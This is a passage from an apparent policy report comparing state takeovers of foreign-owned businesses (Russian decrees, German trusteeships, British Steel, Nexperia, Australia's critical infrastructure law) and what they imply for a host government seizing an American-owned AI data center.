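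The host governments in Cuba and France had taken weeks to act. But the Russian government had been preparing a response to Western measures for about a year, since spring 2022, and had experienced energy managers available at Rosneft. A government without a prepared decree or a suitable manager would probably take longer than Russia did.

These subsidiaries were also easy to seize because both foreign owners had decided in spring 2022 to leave Russia, the government had blocked the sales, and the owners had already written off the assets. OSW concluded that the owners had lost control of the subsidiaries before Putin signed the decree. A company that was still operating a site and had time to lock it would be harder to displace.

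Germany's treatment of Gazprom and Rosneft explains the choice of Unipro fairly well. Five days before the decree, the German parliament passed a law allowing the government to sell Rosneft's German assets. The choice of Fortum is harder to explain. Cleary Gottlieb mentions that a Finnish company had cancelled a nuclear plant contract with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, but OSW found Russia's reasons for choosing Fortum unclear.

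### Danone and Baltika, July 2023

On July 16, 2023, Putin extended the list to two consumer businesses through Decree 520. He added all of Danone Russia, owned by the French food company Danone, and all of Baltika, the brewer owned by Denmark's Carlsberg. They were Russia's second-largest dairy processor and second-largest brewer, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Nationalization of Russian Assets of Investors From Unfriendly States Continues* (2023).

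Neither company had a clear link to energy security or to the German measures, but both owners, like Fortum and Uniper, had already announced that they were leaving Russia. Carlsberg had signed an agreement to sell Baltika but had not named the buyer, according to Interfax's *Russia takes over management of Baltika, Danone's subsidiary* (2023). The decree stopped Carlsberg from completing that sale on its own terms and let the government influence who would get the business.

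Danone Russia's new chief executive was Yakub Zakriev, a nephew of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov. Putin lifted the administration in March 2024, after about eight months, and Danone then sold the company to a Russian buyer called Vamin R. The Insider's *Putin transfers French-owned packaging plant to "temporary management" under Ramzan Kadyrov's nephew* cites an investigation by another outlet, Sistema, which found that assets worth more than €1 billion had gone to companies linked to Kadyrov's circle. A significant part of the purchase money reportedly came from the former Danone business. If so, the ban on selling the listed shares did little to protect the company's cash.

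Danone received about €180 million and recorded a total loss of €1.2 billion, according to finanzen.at's *Nestlé* (2026). The €180 million was less than a fifth of the value Sistema put on the assets.

Carlsberg waited longer, completing the $320 million management buyout of Baltika at the end of 2024, more than 17 months after the takeover. The price was only about a third of Baltika's 2021 sales. UA.News' *Putin transfers Tarkett and Ontex assets in Russia to temporary management* (2026) recounts that Putin took Baltika off the list before Carlsberg agreed to sell it to employees.

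In both cases, the state took over management, kept the owner out for months, returned the owner's right to sell, and then allowed a sale to a local buyer. On paper, the foreign company sold its shares voluntarily. The new owner also got a contract of sale signed by the old one, which is harder to challenge later than a confiscation.

It is difficult to tell how much the administration itself reduced the price, because companies that Russia had not seized were also selling very cheaply. Heineken, which neither 2023 decree named, sold its Russian subsidiary for a symbolic euro and lost €300 million. By October 2024, departing owners could receive only 5% of the market value of their assets under the rules (Artemchuk, 2024, *Finland's largest energy company files €800 million lawsuit against Russia*). OSW had warned that the Kremlin could exempt particular companies from such restrictions,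 which left room for private bargaining. Danone and Carlsberg may therefore have lost most of the value because they were leaving Russia, rather than because of the temporary administration.

#### How the dairy business performed

Losing its parent does not seem to have hurt Danone Russia much. The company, now called H&N and known by its brand Logika Moloka, had revenue of 130 billion rubles in 2025, 23% more than in 2024, and a profit of 20 billion, according to RTVI's *1,7 млрд выручки* (2026). In 2022, its last full year under Danone, it had revenue of 92.9 billion rubles and a profit of 5.6 billion. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, and a company can raise its short-term profit by cutting investment or no longer paying a foreign parent for services. Still, they are good evidence that the dairies kept running.

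That success is little evidence that a host state could run a seized AI cluster. A dairy has its recipes, suppliers, machinery and trained workers in the host country, and it can operate without ongoing permission from Paris. The same is broadly true of breweries and power plants. A cluster whose control plane is in the United States may need ongoing permission from there to operate.

### Carlsberg's brands in the Russian courts

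Carlsberg still owned brands that Baltika needed. A framework license agreement had allowed Baltika to make drinks under those brands since 2013. After Putin handed Baltika's shares to Rosimushchestvo, Carlsberg ended the licenses for Carlsberg, Tuborg, Holsten, Kronenbourg and other international and regional brands, and claimed that the breweries could no longer use the names.

Baltika sued in the Arbitration Court of St. Petersburg and Leningrad Region, a state commercial court despite its name. In December 2023 the court granted Baltika's claim in full, according to News.ru's *Суд оставил «Балтике» право использовать бренды пива Carlsberg*. The court found that Carlsberg could not end the agreement unilaterally, so Baltika kept the right to use the brands.

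Under its new management, Baltika then asked the same court to order Carlsberg to pay 6.24 billion Danish kroner, or 84.1 billion rubles, for losses caused by the withdrawal of the licenses, as News.ru's *Российские пивовары потребовали деньги за ушедшие западные бренды* reported. The claim was equal to more than four-fifths of Baltika's 2022 revenue.

After a closed hearing, the court also invalidated Carlsberg Kazakhstan's license to use Baltika's trademarks and designs in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Ukraine and other countries. The Russian side kept using the parent's brands in Russia while trying to stop the parent's group from using Baltika's brands elsewhere. Enforcing the ruling abroad would depend on foreign courts.

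Like Baltika, the brewer AB InBev Efes sued a former affiliate. In December 2024 Putin put the international owners' stake in the company under the management of a Russian company. The brewer later won a judgment of about 3 billion rubles against its former sister company in Ukraine, also behind closed doors, according to 72news.ru's *Российский суд взыскал 3 млрд рублей с украинской пивоваренной компании*.

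Carlsberg's licenses were worth much less to it once Russian courts sided with Baltika. A trademark lets its owner ask a court to stop others from using a name. Baltika's brewers already knew how to make the beer, and Carlsberg needed a Russian court to stop them from putting Tuborg labels on bottles in St. Petersburg.

The withdrawal may have hurt Baltika anyway. Experts cited by News.ru thought limits on producing Carlsberg's brands could have contributed to the losses behind the lawsuit. But a plaintiff has a reason to exaggerate its losses, so the size of the claim is poor evidence of the actual damage.

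For a data center, the case is most relevant to software licenses and other intangible rights. If an American company ended its subsidiary's license to use cluster management software, a host court could declare the license still valid, and local engineers could keep using any working copy on the site. They could probably also use model weights stored there in readable form.

A court could not supply a missing cryptographic key. It could order the American parent to provide the key and fine it for refusing, but it could not decrypt the storage or make a server in the United States accept a login. Because the owner's technical control does not depend on a local judge, it is much stronger than Carlsberg's control of its brands. A ruling would mainly put pressure on the parent, especially if the parent had other offices, customers or bank accounts in the host state that a court could reach.

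### American owners and private managers

Russia continued to use the procedure after the first four takeovers, eventually against American owners. In October 2024 Rosimushchestvo took over the companies of Glavprodukt, a canned food group controlled by the American company Universal Beverage, according to Expert's *Владимир Путин передал российские активы JTI во временное управление* (2026). Russia took over two more American-owned businesses in autumn 2026, although their US parents held both through European subsidiaries.

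| Date | Business | Foreign owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Fortum's Russian subsidiary and Unipro | Fortum (Finland) and Uniper (Germany) | Rosimushchestvo |
| July 2023 | Danone Russia and Baltika | Danone (France) and Carlsberg (Denmark) | Rosimushchestvo |
| October 2024 | Glavprodukt | Universal Beverage (US) | Rosimushchestvo |
| September 17, 2026 | Nestlé, Auchan, FM Logistic and Lemana Pro | Swiss and French groups, and a UAE-registered company | L.E.V. Management |
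| September 21, 2026 | Aptar Vladimir | AptarGroup (US), through a French subsidiary | H&N, formerly Danone Russia |
| October 15, 2026 | Tarkett, Ontex, Menshen, Kappa Rus and Eviosys | European groups and Sonoco (US), through a Dutch subsidiary | Tsentr Kapital |
| Late 2026 | Four companies of Japan Tobacco International (JTI) | JTI | Promyshlennye Aktivy |

The American businesses were small compared with their parents. Aptar Vladimir, a packaging plant, had revenue of about 1.75 billion rubles (roughly $20 million) in 2025, or about half a percent of AptarGroup's worldwide sales of $3.8 billion. Eviosys, which makes metal packaging, had revenue of 6.1 billion rubles, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Hands Control of 5 Western Firms to Ukraine War Veteran* (2026). These cases show that American ownership does not protect a company from the procedure, but they are a poor guide to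 how Washington would react if a host seized an AI cluster that cost billions of dollars.

The targets in 2026 also included companies that had chosen to stay. Nestlé had stopped new investment in Russia and reduced its product range, but it kept its six factories open. In mid-August a newspaper reported that the company KS Logistika wanted the government to put Nestlé under external management, complaining that Nestlé was not expanding its capacity and no longer exported goods made in Russia. Nestlé said no state body had contacted it. The government planned to examine the request by the end of the year, but Putin signed the decree on September 17.

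A company under a halt order might have similarly little warning. The Nestlé case also suggests that pressure for a takeover can come from local businesses that want the assets, whatever reason the government later gives. In an AI dispute, a local cloud provider or the building's owner could have the same motive.

#### Managers without experience

Several of the new managers had almost no business of their own. L.E.V. Management, which received control of 16 Russian companies, had share capital of 15,000 rubles, less than $200. Its chief executive had started on September 10, only a week before the decree, according to Vedomosti's *Путин передал завод американского Aptar во временное управление «Логике молока»* (2026). The Insider found that a registrar's website was still offering the company for sale as a ready-made shell for 450,000 rubles, or $5,340.

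Tsentr Kapital, registered in February 2026, belongs to Marat Mirkhaidarov, a former regional official who fought in Ukraine. The company took charge of five manufacturers with combined revenue of more than 53 billion rubles, about $633 million. "No one has taken anything from anyone," Mirkhaidarov said, as quoted in UA.News' *Putin transferred the assets of five foreign companies to a Russian businessman*. He said he was ready to return control as soon as Putin asked.

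Such companies can take over large businesses because the existing employees keep running them. On September 21, L.E.V. Management asked Auchan and Lemana Pro, a home improvement chain, to keep their purchasing, deliveries, stores and jobs as they were, according to Swissinfo's *Putin pone bajo «control temporal» de Rusia activos de la francesa Aptar*. When the decree appeared, Lemana Pro had said that it had received no official documents and its stores were working normally.

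An inexperienced manager of a data center could likewise rely on the site technicians, but probably not on the American parent's cluster engineers. H&N is a partial exception to the Russian managers' inexperience because it is a large manufacturer, but its experience is in dairy products, not packaging.

#### Faster sales of state property

In autumn 2025 Putin signed a decree to speed up the privatization of state property. It creates a special procedure with shorter deadlines and makes one bank, PSB, the sole organizer of the sales, according to *Պուտինը հրամանագիր է ստորագրել, ըստ երևույթին, ուղղված ՌԴ-ում գործող եվրոպական ընկերությունների ակտիվներին*, a report by Azatutyun, Radio Free Europe's Armenian service. Azatutyun described the decree as an apparent response to the EU's plan to use frozen Russian assets to finance a loan to Ukraine.

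Property under temporary administration still belongs to its foreign owner, and the procedure does not remove the ban on selling it. The government would presumably have to take ownership first. It could then resell a seized business quickly, before the former owner had time to negotiate.

Russia has a financial reason to force more sales. Sales of property confiscated from people and companies brought in about $4.6 billion from January through November 2026, compared with $1.1 billion in all of 2025, according to UA.News' *Putin transferred Russian assets held by Japan Tobacco International to a company* (2026). The figures come secondhand from Russian media and do not separate foreign owners from Russian ones, so they are only weak evidence that temporary administration will lead to more forced sales.

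### The 2026 decree on critical infrastructure

Russia's Decree 604, issued in August 2026, fits data centers better than Decree 302. It allows temporary state control when a company fails to protect critical infrastructure adequately, according to The Insider's *Putin authorizes the seizure of corporate assets* (2026). The decree covers energy, transport, utilities and communications facilities. The government can also apply it to other sites it considers particularly important for security, economic stability or the population.

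Putin signed it during a sharp increase in Ukrainian drone attacks on refineries and warehouses, and poor protection against drones is one of the grounds for taking control. But the grounds also include threatening a facility's normal operation and restoring a damaged facility too slowly. The government makes the decision on the president's instructions, and its control again has no time limit. As under Decree 302, the manager gets the owner's powers except the right to sell.

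A data center might qualify as a communications facility, and an important one could almost certainly fall under the open-ended category. If its American operator locked the machines remotely, officials could argue that it had threatened the site's normal operation. They would not need to show that the United States had taken Russian property or that the owner came from an unfriendly state. This argument would stretch a decree that Putin wrote mainly for physical attacks, though the wording leaves a lot to the government's judgment.

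A company that locked its systems early might therefore give a hostile host state a clearer legal reason to seize the building. The company could still prefer that outcome if it valued the weights and the training run more than the building and equipment.

### What the former owners have recovered

Fortum sent Russia notices of dispute in July 2023, but said that Russia "failed to engage in any settlement discussions" (The Moscow Times, 2024). In February 2024 it began international arbitration under Russia's bilateral investment treaties with the Netherlands and Sweden, according to Fortum's *Legal Proceedings Against the Russian Federation* (2024). The company estimated its claim at several billion euros. *Russian Federation*, a list of such disputes kept by the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, still showed the case as pending in December 2025.

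Fortum has also sued its former subsidiary, now called Forward Energo, to recover about €600 million in loans. Interest brought the claim to around €800 million. The loan agreements gave Dutch courts jurisdiction, so Fortum could sue without waiting for a tribunal to decide whether Russia had expropriated its shares. An American parent that had lent money or leased chips to its foreign subsidiary might have a similar contract claim. The parent would still need to find assets it could reach outside the host state.

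Russian companies have also made claims. In May 2025, three Rosatom companies sued Fortum and the Finnish steelmaker Outokumpu in Moscow for 227.8 billion rubles over the canceled nuclear plant. A hearing is due on November 26, 2026. In October 2026, Rosatom announced that an international arbitral tribunal had found the cancellation unlawful, according to Interfax's *Международный арбитражный суд признал незаконным расторжение контракта по АЭС "Ханхикиви"*. If Fortum and Russia negotiate, each side could offer to drop its claims against the other.

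In June 2024, Uniper won an award of more than €13 billion for natural gas that Gazprom had failed to deliver, not for the loss of Unipro. Its chief executive expected to receive little of the money, according to Hellenic Shipping News' *Uniper wins $14 billion arbitration ruling against Gazprom*. Gazprom had already obtained a ruling from a St. Petersburg court that would fine Uniper and a subsidiary €14.3 billion if they continued the arbitration. Uniper's clearest benefit was the right to end its gas contracts, which it could do without any payment from Gazprom.

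Danone and Carlsberg sold at large discounts, but each received a definite sum within a year and a half of losing control, while Fortum has spent years on its claims. A company that lost a data center might face a similar choice, and its position would be worse if newer chips were quickly reducing the value of the ones it lost.

Russia also had relatively little more to lose by taking these businesses. OSW estimates that by April 2023, Western governments had already frozen about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and about $60 billion belonging to Russian companies and individuals. Many Western companies were leaving anyway. A Gulf or European government that depended on American chips and wanted more foreign investment would have much more to lose by seizing a data center.

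OSW thought the Russian government had stopped short of nationalization in 2023 partly to avoid frightening companies from non-Western countries. In September 2026, however, the government took control of Lemana Pro, although a company registered in the UAE owned 99.993% of it, according to Standart's *Кремъл пренареди бизнеса на западни гиганти в Русия*. The French group Adeo had sold that stake to the UAE company in 2023 and kept the remaining 0.007%. Moving ownership to a friendlier country did not protect the business, though officials may have considered the new owner still connected to Adeo.

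## European governments that took control of foreign-owned plants

Germany put two Russian-owned energy companies under state control in 2022, and Russia cited Germany's actions a year later to justify Decree 302. Britain took over a Chinese-owned steelworks in April 2025, and the Netherlands intervened at a Chinese-owned chipmaker that September. All three countries have independent courts and strong protection for private property, but each government found a legal way to remove a foreign owner from control within days.

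### Germany's trusteeships

Gazprom Germania, the German holding company of Russia's state gas company, Gazprom, traded gas and ran storage sites, including Germany's largest. On April 1, 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom announced that it had given up the company. The new owner was obscure and had ordered the company's liquidation. On April 4, the German economy ministry made the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the company's trustee. The regulator took over the shareholders' voting rights and could dismiss or instruct managers, but it did not take ownership.

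The ministry based this first order on the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which was written to restrict particular transactions and was not an obvious tool for running a gas company. In May, parliament added a purpose-built trusteeship to the Energy Security Act, a 1975 law dating from the oil crisis. The ministry can use it when a company that operates critical energy infrastructure is in real danger of failing to do its job and that failure would threaten the energy supply. Each order lasts up to six months, and the ministry can renew it. The amended act also allows expropriation, with compensation, as a last resort.

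Russia retaliated in May 2022 by banning business with Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries, so they stopped receiving Russian gas. The trustee had the offices, storage sites and customers, but had to buy replacement gas at much higher prices, using billions of euros in state loans. In November, after just over seven months of trusteeship, the German government nationalized the company, by then renamed SEFE.

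As in Cuba, the former owner cut off a supply that the plant needed, and the host found a substitute. Germany could buy gas from other countries, though at a high price, but a host that seizes a data center cannot buy the keys to it from another supplier.

#### Rosneft Deutschland

The second company, Rosneft Deutschland, belongs to the Russian state oil company Rosneft and owns stakes in three refineries. It accounts for about 13% of Germany's oil-processing capacity, according to Volksstimme's *Treuhandverwaltung für Rosneft Deutschland verlängert*. The refinery at Schwedt, northeast of Berlin, supplies most of the capital's fuel.

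Germany's economy ministry put Rosneft Deutschland under trusteeship on September 16, 2022, using the amended Energy Security Act. Banks, insurers and suppliers were pulling back from the company because it was Russian-owned. Germany had also decided to stop buying the Russian pipeline oil that the Schwedt refinery had processed for decades, and Rosneft had little reason to help the refinery switch to other crude. Schwedt ran well below capacity in early 2023, then recovered as oil arrived by ship and from Kazakhstan.

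Rosneft sued, and the Federal Administrative Court rejected its case in March 2023. The court accepted that the ministry could act without hearing Rosneft first, because the company might have used the warning to move assets out of reach. A government could make the same argument even more easily about a data center, since an operator could lock the machines with a few minutes' notice.

The ministry renewed the trusteeship every six months until February 2026, when it switched to an indefinite one under a new provision of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. Rosneft keeps most of the shares but can't vote them. UNN's *EU to allow Berlin long-term control over Rosneft's German assets*, which relays a Reuters report, describes the arrangement as an attempt to avoid both expropriation and lawsuits. Rosneft also challenged the indefinite trusteeship in court, but the case is now on hold, according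 to the German government's answer reported in *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026). A tribunal might well consider Rosneft's loss of control over the business for more than four years an indirect expropriation.

Leaving title with Rosneft also created a problem when the United States imposed sanctions on the company. In October 2025, Washington gave Germany six months to resolve the ownership of Rosneft's German assets. Germany obtained an exemption for Schwedt, due to expire on April 29, 2026. Even so, the refinery's managers privately warned the government early that year that the sanctions were hurting business and threatening Berlin's fuel supply, UNN reports.

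A host government can control every decision at a plant and still need American permission for the plant to do business normally. Germany asked for that permission and received it, but a government that had just seized an American data center probably would not get it.

### British Steel, April 2025

British Steel is the clearest recent case of a host government taking control of a plant because its foreign owner meant to close it. The Chinese industrial group Jingye bought the company out of insolvency in 2020. British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe, in eastern England, has the country's last two operating blast furnaces. Blast furnaces run continuously and are expensive and difficult to restart if they cool too far.

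Jingye and the British government had been negotiating since January 2023 over public money to replace the furnaces with electric ones. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) describes in detail how the talks failed. On March 24, 2025, the government offered £500 million. Jingye, which said it was losing £700,000 a day, rejected the offer the next day. On March 27, British Steel began consulting its workers on closing the furnaces, possibly as early as June.

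Officials at the Department for Business and Trade initially advised ministers to let the Scunthorpe furnaces close. On March 28 they wrote that there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe." They later told the auditors that the department had no budget or legal power to intervene at that point. In 2023 they had concluded that national security did not justify keeping the furnaces.

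Their advice held for about two weeks. On March 31 the department learned that orders for raw materials were being canceled and cargoes diverted, which left only days of stock above minimum levels. The department offered to buy the materials, but by April 10 it had no agreement with Jingye. On Saturday, April 12, Parliament returned from its Easter recess and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day. Officials were at the works that evening with advisers from the accounting firm EY. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and blocked their access to the company's accounts.

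A company that checks only a host country's existing laws could therefore underestimate its risk. Britain had control of the plant by Saturday night, even though it had no suitable law the day before. Officials had considered emergency legislation as early as October 2024, so the response was not entirely improvised.

#### What the act allows

The UK's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* grants powers in two stages. First, if a steel company has stopped using equipment in England, or might stop, the business secretary can direct it to keep the equipment in use if he considers that to be in the public interest. He can tell the company to sign contracts, hire people, appoint officers or pay suppliers. The company's directors must also obey.

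If the company disobeys, or the secretary thinks it might, he can do anything with the equipment that the company could. This includes entering by force and taking over management. He doesn't need a court order for either stage. The company keeps title throughout.

Several other provisions deal with people who might resist:

- A parent company or other member of the group commits an offense if it deliberately hinders the subsidiary from obeying.
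- Once the secretary has stepped in, he can demand reasonable help from anyone on the site and anyone who has dealings with the company or the equipment.
- People who obey are protected against lawsuits over what they did.
- Individuals who break these rules face up to two years in prison.

The act covers only steelmakers, but Parliament could pass a similar law for data centers just as quickly. The duty to help would then apply, at least formally, to the remote engineers who manage a cluster. The protection against lawsuits would help local technicians who feared their American employer would sue them for cooperating, but it would not protect anyone from prosecution in the United States.

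The power in the second stage is also limited, because the secretary can do only what the company could do. That was enough at Scunthorpe because British Steel's own employees knew how to run the furnaces. At a data center, a minister, like a temporary administrator, would get only what the subsidiary had.

#### How the works ran without Jingye

The government first had to secure raw materials. It bought about £17 million worth directly, and a first delivery reached the nearby port on April 15. Ten days later the works was within one day of its minimum stock of iron ore pellets. The next ship arrived on April 30. Stocks then recovered, and by January 2026 managers had rated them as satisfactory for 27 weeks in a row.

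Both furnaces kept running, and British Steel withdrew its redundancy plans on April 22. The workforce grew from 3,683 permanent employees to 4,052 by the end of January 2026. The works produced less steel than planned almost every week, and in December 2025 both furnaces had long unplanned outages. The National Audit Office attributes the shortfall partly to old equipment and years of low investment in maintenance, so the takeover may have contributed little to it.

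The government spent £377 million keeping the works open from April 12, 2025, to January 31, 2026. Of this, £359 million went to British Steel, an average of £1.2 million a day, and more than half of the company's funding paid for raw materials. By mid-May, British Steel had received about £484 million in total, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), which publishes parliamentary records. British Steel legally owes the money to the state, but there is no repayment schedule, and the auditors doubted that the company could repay it.

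The government could spend so much partly because it had set itself no limit. The business secretary used a formal direction to override the usual spending checks because officials had no time to assess whether the intervention was feasible or good value.

Jingye was also trying to close the plant slowly, by canceling cargoes. This gave the government 12 days between the first sign of trouble and the takeover, and the furnaces were still hot when officials arrived. A company running a data center remotely would not give the host government that much time. However, stopping a training run does less damage than letting a furnace go cold, if someone has kept a usable checkpoint.

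#### From control to ownership

Jingye kept its shares in British Steel for another 15 months. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill that would let it nationalize the company. The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 became law on July 15, and ministers signed the British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026 the same day. The transfer took effect on July 16, before Parliament had seen the regulations.

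Blair McDougall, a junior business minister, apologized for this and said the government had acted outside working hours because of commercial and diplomatic sensitivities and to keep the works running, according to a transcript in Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026). He also told Parliament that an independent valuer, to be appointed in the autumn, would decide on compensation, which "could be nil."

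Jingye demanded compensation, arguing that the nationalization had damaged Britain's credibility with foreign investors and caused losses at the company, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese company demands compensation from UK over British Steel nationalisation* (2026). In a statement on July 21, Jingye Steel (2026) also threatened legal action against individual officials and members of British Steel's management. That threat could make managers elsewhere hesitate to work for a host government, even where a statute protects them in local courts.

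British Steel's owner could plausibly receive no compensation because the company was in such poor condition. Its debts were forecast to exceed its assets by £866 million in June 2026, partly because of the state's own loans. A modern AI cluster would be worth billions of dollars on the day of a seizure, so a valuer could hardly justify zero compensation in good faith.

### Nexperia in the Netherlands and China

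Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips in enormous numbers, and carmakers depend on them. Its head office is in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and the Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2018. Nexperia's factories in Germany and Britain make wafers, silicon discs that each hold many unfinished chips. Most of the wafers then go to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, where workers cut, package and test the chips.

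On September 30, 2025, Dutch Economic Affairs Minister Vincent Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure essential goods in an emergency. He feared that Nexperia's owner was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe. For up to a year, Nexperia could not move assets, intellectual property or staff without his approval, and he could block or reverse its decisions. He did not take ownership of the company or appoint a manager, and ordinary production could continue. The government kept the order secret until October 12.

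Meanwhile, Nexperia's European executives went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. On October 1 the court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech. A week later it placed the voting rights on almost all of Wingtech's shares under independent administration. It based both decisions on how Zhang ran the company. The court later found signs that he had changed Nexperia's strategy without internal consultation because of approaching sanctions, restricted the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

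The court's role resembles that of the French judges in the Fruehauf case, where local directors also went to court against a foreign majority. Karremans suspended the ministerial order in November 2025 as a gesture of goodwill toward China, but Wingtech did not regain control because the court's measures remained in force. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended, as Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026) reported. A host government whose courts have this power can withdraw its own order under diplomatic pressure without returning control to the foreign owner.

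#### Why Dutch control stopped at the Chinese plant

China responded in early October by blocking exports of Nexperia chips from its Chinese plant. Honda halted production of some cars, and other manufacturers looked urgently for alternatives. China eased the ban after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month.

In October, Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from the head office in Nijmegen. The head office accused them of opening unauthorized bank accounts and refusing to pay for wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. The head office stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant, and the Chinese side complained that this was disrupting production.

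Nexperia's Dutch parent company owned 100% of three of these subsidiaries and 99% of another, and the Dutch courts had settled who could run the parent, but the managers in China still did not obey. They had the machines, the workers and the Chinese government's support. The Chinese plant has since started approving wafers from domestic suppliers and making chips from them. Nexperia admits it has no control there.

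It is unclear how closely the Chinese plant has matched its old output, but a lawsuit by Nexperia suggests that the Chinese operation has not failed. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China.

The Dutch authorities held the head office, and the disputed plant was abroad. A host government that seized an American-owned data center would instead hold the plant, while the head office would be in the United States. The host would be in the position of the managers in Dongguan, which is an encouraging precedent for it because they ignored their head office for more than a year and found a substitute for the supply it withheld.

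The encouragement is limited because a packaging plant can work on any suitable wafer, and China's large chip industry could make such wafers. The machines in Dongguan, like those in Danone's Russian dairies, could also run without the head office's permission.

#### The dispute in late 2026

Both sides are still litigating in the courts available to them. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries, worth about $318 million, until August 2029. The freeze supports Wingtech's damages claim of 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and would delay any settlement that divided up the Chinese business.

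On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it did not comply. Wingtech said the ruling had no legal effect in China and that it would appeal, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The officials appointed by the Dutch court are asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. The officials deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech claims they proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

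Wingtech still has title to Nexperia, but its revenue in the first half of 2026 fell by more than 90% from a year earlier. Its auditor could not verify 57% of its assets, mostly because they are held by Nexperia companies that Wingtech can't access. Tom's Hardware reports that Wingtech's shares now carry a warning that the stock exchange might delist them.

### Comparing the three countries

| Company | What prompted the takeover | Legal form | Speed | Output | Title in late 2026 |
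|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazprom Germania | Gazprom abandoned it and the new owner ordered liquidation | Trusteeship, then nationalization | Three days after Gazprom's announcement | Gas supply continued with costly replacements | German state |
| Rosneft Deutschland | Business partners withdrew and Germany gave up Russian oil | Trusteeship, now indefinite | Control on the day of the order | Refineries kept running, Schwedt below capacity at first | Mostly Rosneft |
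| British Steel | Jingye moved to close the furnaces | Government directions and control, then nationalization | Control on the day the law passed | Furnaces kept running, but below plan | British state |
| Nexperia | Fear that technology and capacity would leave Europe | Ministerial order and court control of voting rights | Order and court suspension within two days | European factories kept running, Chinese plant broke away | Wingtech, without its votes |

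In all three countries, the government acted because it expected the owner to abandon, close, neglect or move something the country needed. An AI company that stopped a training run under a halt order would give a host government a similar reason to act. The government would have to argue that the country needed the computation. That would be harder to show than a need for heating gas or railway track, unless hospitals or public services were already using the same site.

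All of the governments first took control without taking ownership. Germany and Britain later nationalized the two companies on which they were spending the most public money. That makes sense, since a government that covers a company's losses will not want the foreign shareholders to benefit if it recovers. Rosneft Deutschland could largely cover its own costs, and its shareholders still have their shares. A seized data center with no paying customers would be more like British Steel.

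The governments kept production going wherever the plant was on their own territory, the workforce cooperated and supplies were available from another source. The Dutch government failed to do so only at a plant in another country. As in Russia, though, the local staff already knew how to run the plants.

The owners were also all Russian or Chinese, and none of these takeovers put a European government in conflict with Washington. The Dutch order at Nexperia was in line with American pressure. Court documents show that American officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape US export restrictions. In the Rosneft case, Germany worked within the American sanctions and asked for an exemption.

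McDougall insisted that Britain nationalized British Steel "in the national interest, not because of the national identity" of its owner. The 2025 act supports his claim, as it applies to any steelmaker. But Britain could take a steelworks from Jingye without risking its supply of advanced chips or its military alliance. When European governments defied Washington in 1982, they used much milder measures. No European government in any of these cases has removed an unwilling American owner from a plant that Washington wanted stopped.

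## Emergency powers that host governments hold over data centers

Britain had to pass a new law before it could take over the Scunthorpe steelworks, but a government that wants to intervene at a data center may already have the legal power to do so. Brookings warns that host governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or "alter operations," and that even close allies' laws do not always fit US interests. Of the seven countries considered here, Australia has the most detailed statute for this purpose, and it covers commercial computing by name. The others would mostly have to use general emergency or requisition powers.

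### Australia's critical infrastructure law

As of June 4, 2026, Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* applies to 11 sectors, including data storage or processing.

The Australian government's strongest powers depend on whether a "critical infrastructure asset" is involved. A data center qualifies automatically if a commercial provider knowingly uses it wholly or mainly to handle "business critical data" for an Australian government body or for the operator of other critical infrastructure, such as a major bank. A cluster that mainly trains an American company's AI model would not qualify automatically.

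The home affairs minister can still bring such a cluster under the act by privately declaring it critical, and disclosing the declaration is an offense. The minister must be satisfied that the cluster is critical to Australia's social or economic stability, its defense or its national security. There must also be a risk in the public knowing its status. The company normally gets 28 days to comment, but the minister can shorten this period in urgent circumstances, and the act sets no minimum.

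The site must also relate to one of the 11 sectors. A company that rents out computing power clearly provides a data processing service, but one that only trains its own models on its own machines could argue that it sells no such service from the site.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 may soon cover AI services explicitly. Rob Nicholls argued in *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review* that it does not do so now. An independent review by Jill Slay, a cyber security academic, then recommended extending the act to AI and very large cloud providers. White & Case's *Review of the SOCI Act* (2026) reports that the government accepted all six of her recommendations and consulted on a second round of reforms until July 31. According to the law firm Maddocks (2026), the proposals include widening the definition of a cyber security incident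 to cover AI and automated systems.

#### Directions to the company

The minister has two ways to give a company orders. The slower one applies when he sees a risk of an act or omission that would be "prejudicial to security." The legislation borrows its definition of security from the law on Australia's domestic intelligence agency, which is mainly concerned with threats such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference. An American halt order, issued openly to an American company, does not fit these categories easily.

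Before giving this kind of direction, the minister must have an adverse security assessment of the company, try to negotiate in good faith, consult the state government, and give the company notice, normally of 28 days. The Department of Home Affairs (2026) has proposed amending these powers.

The faster route is for serious incidents, and its steps run in this order:

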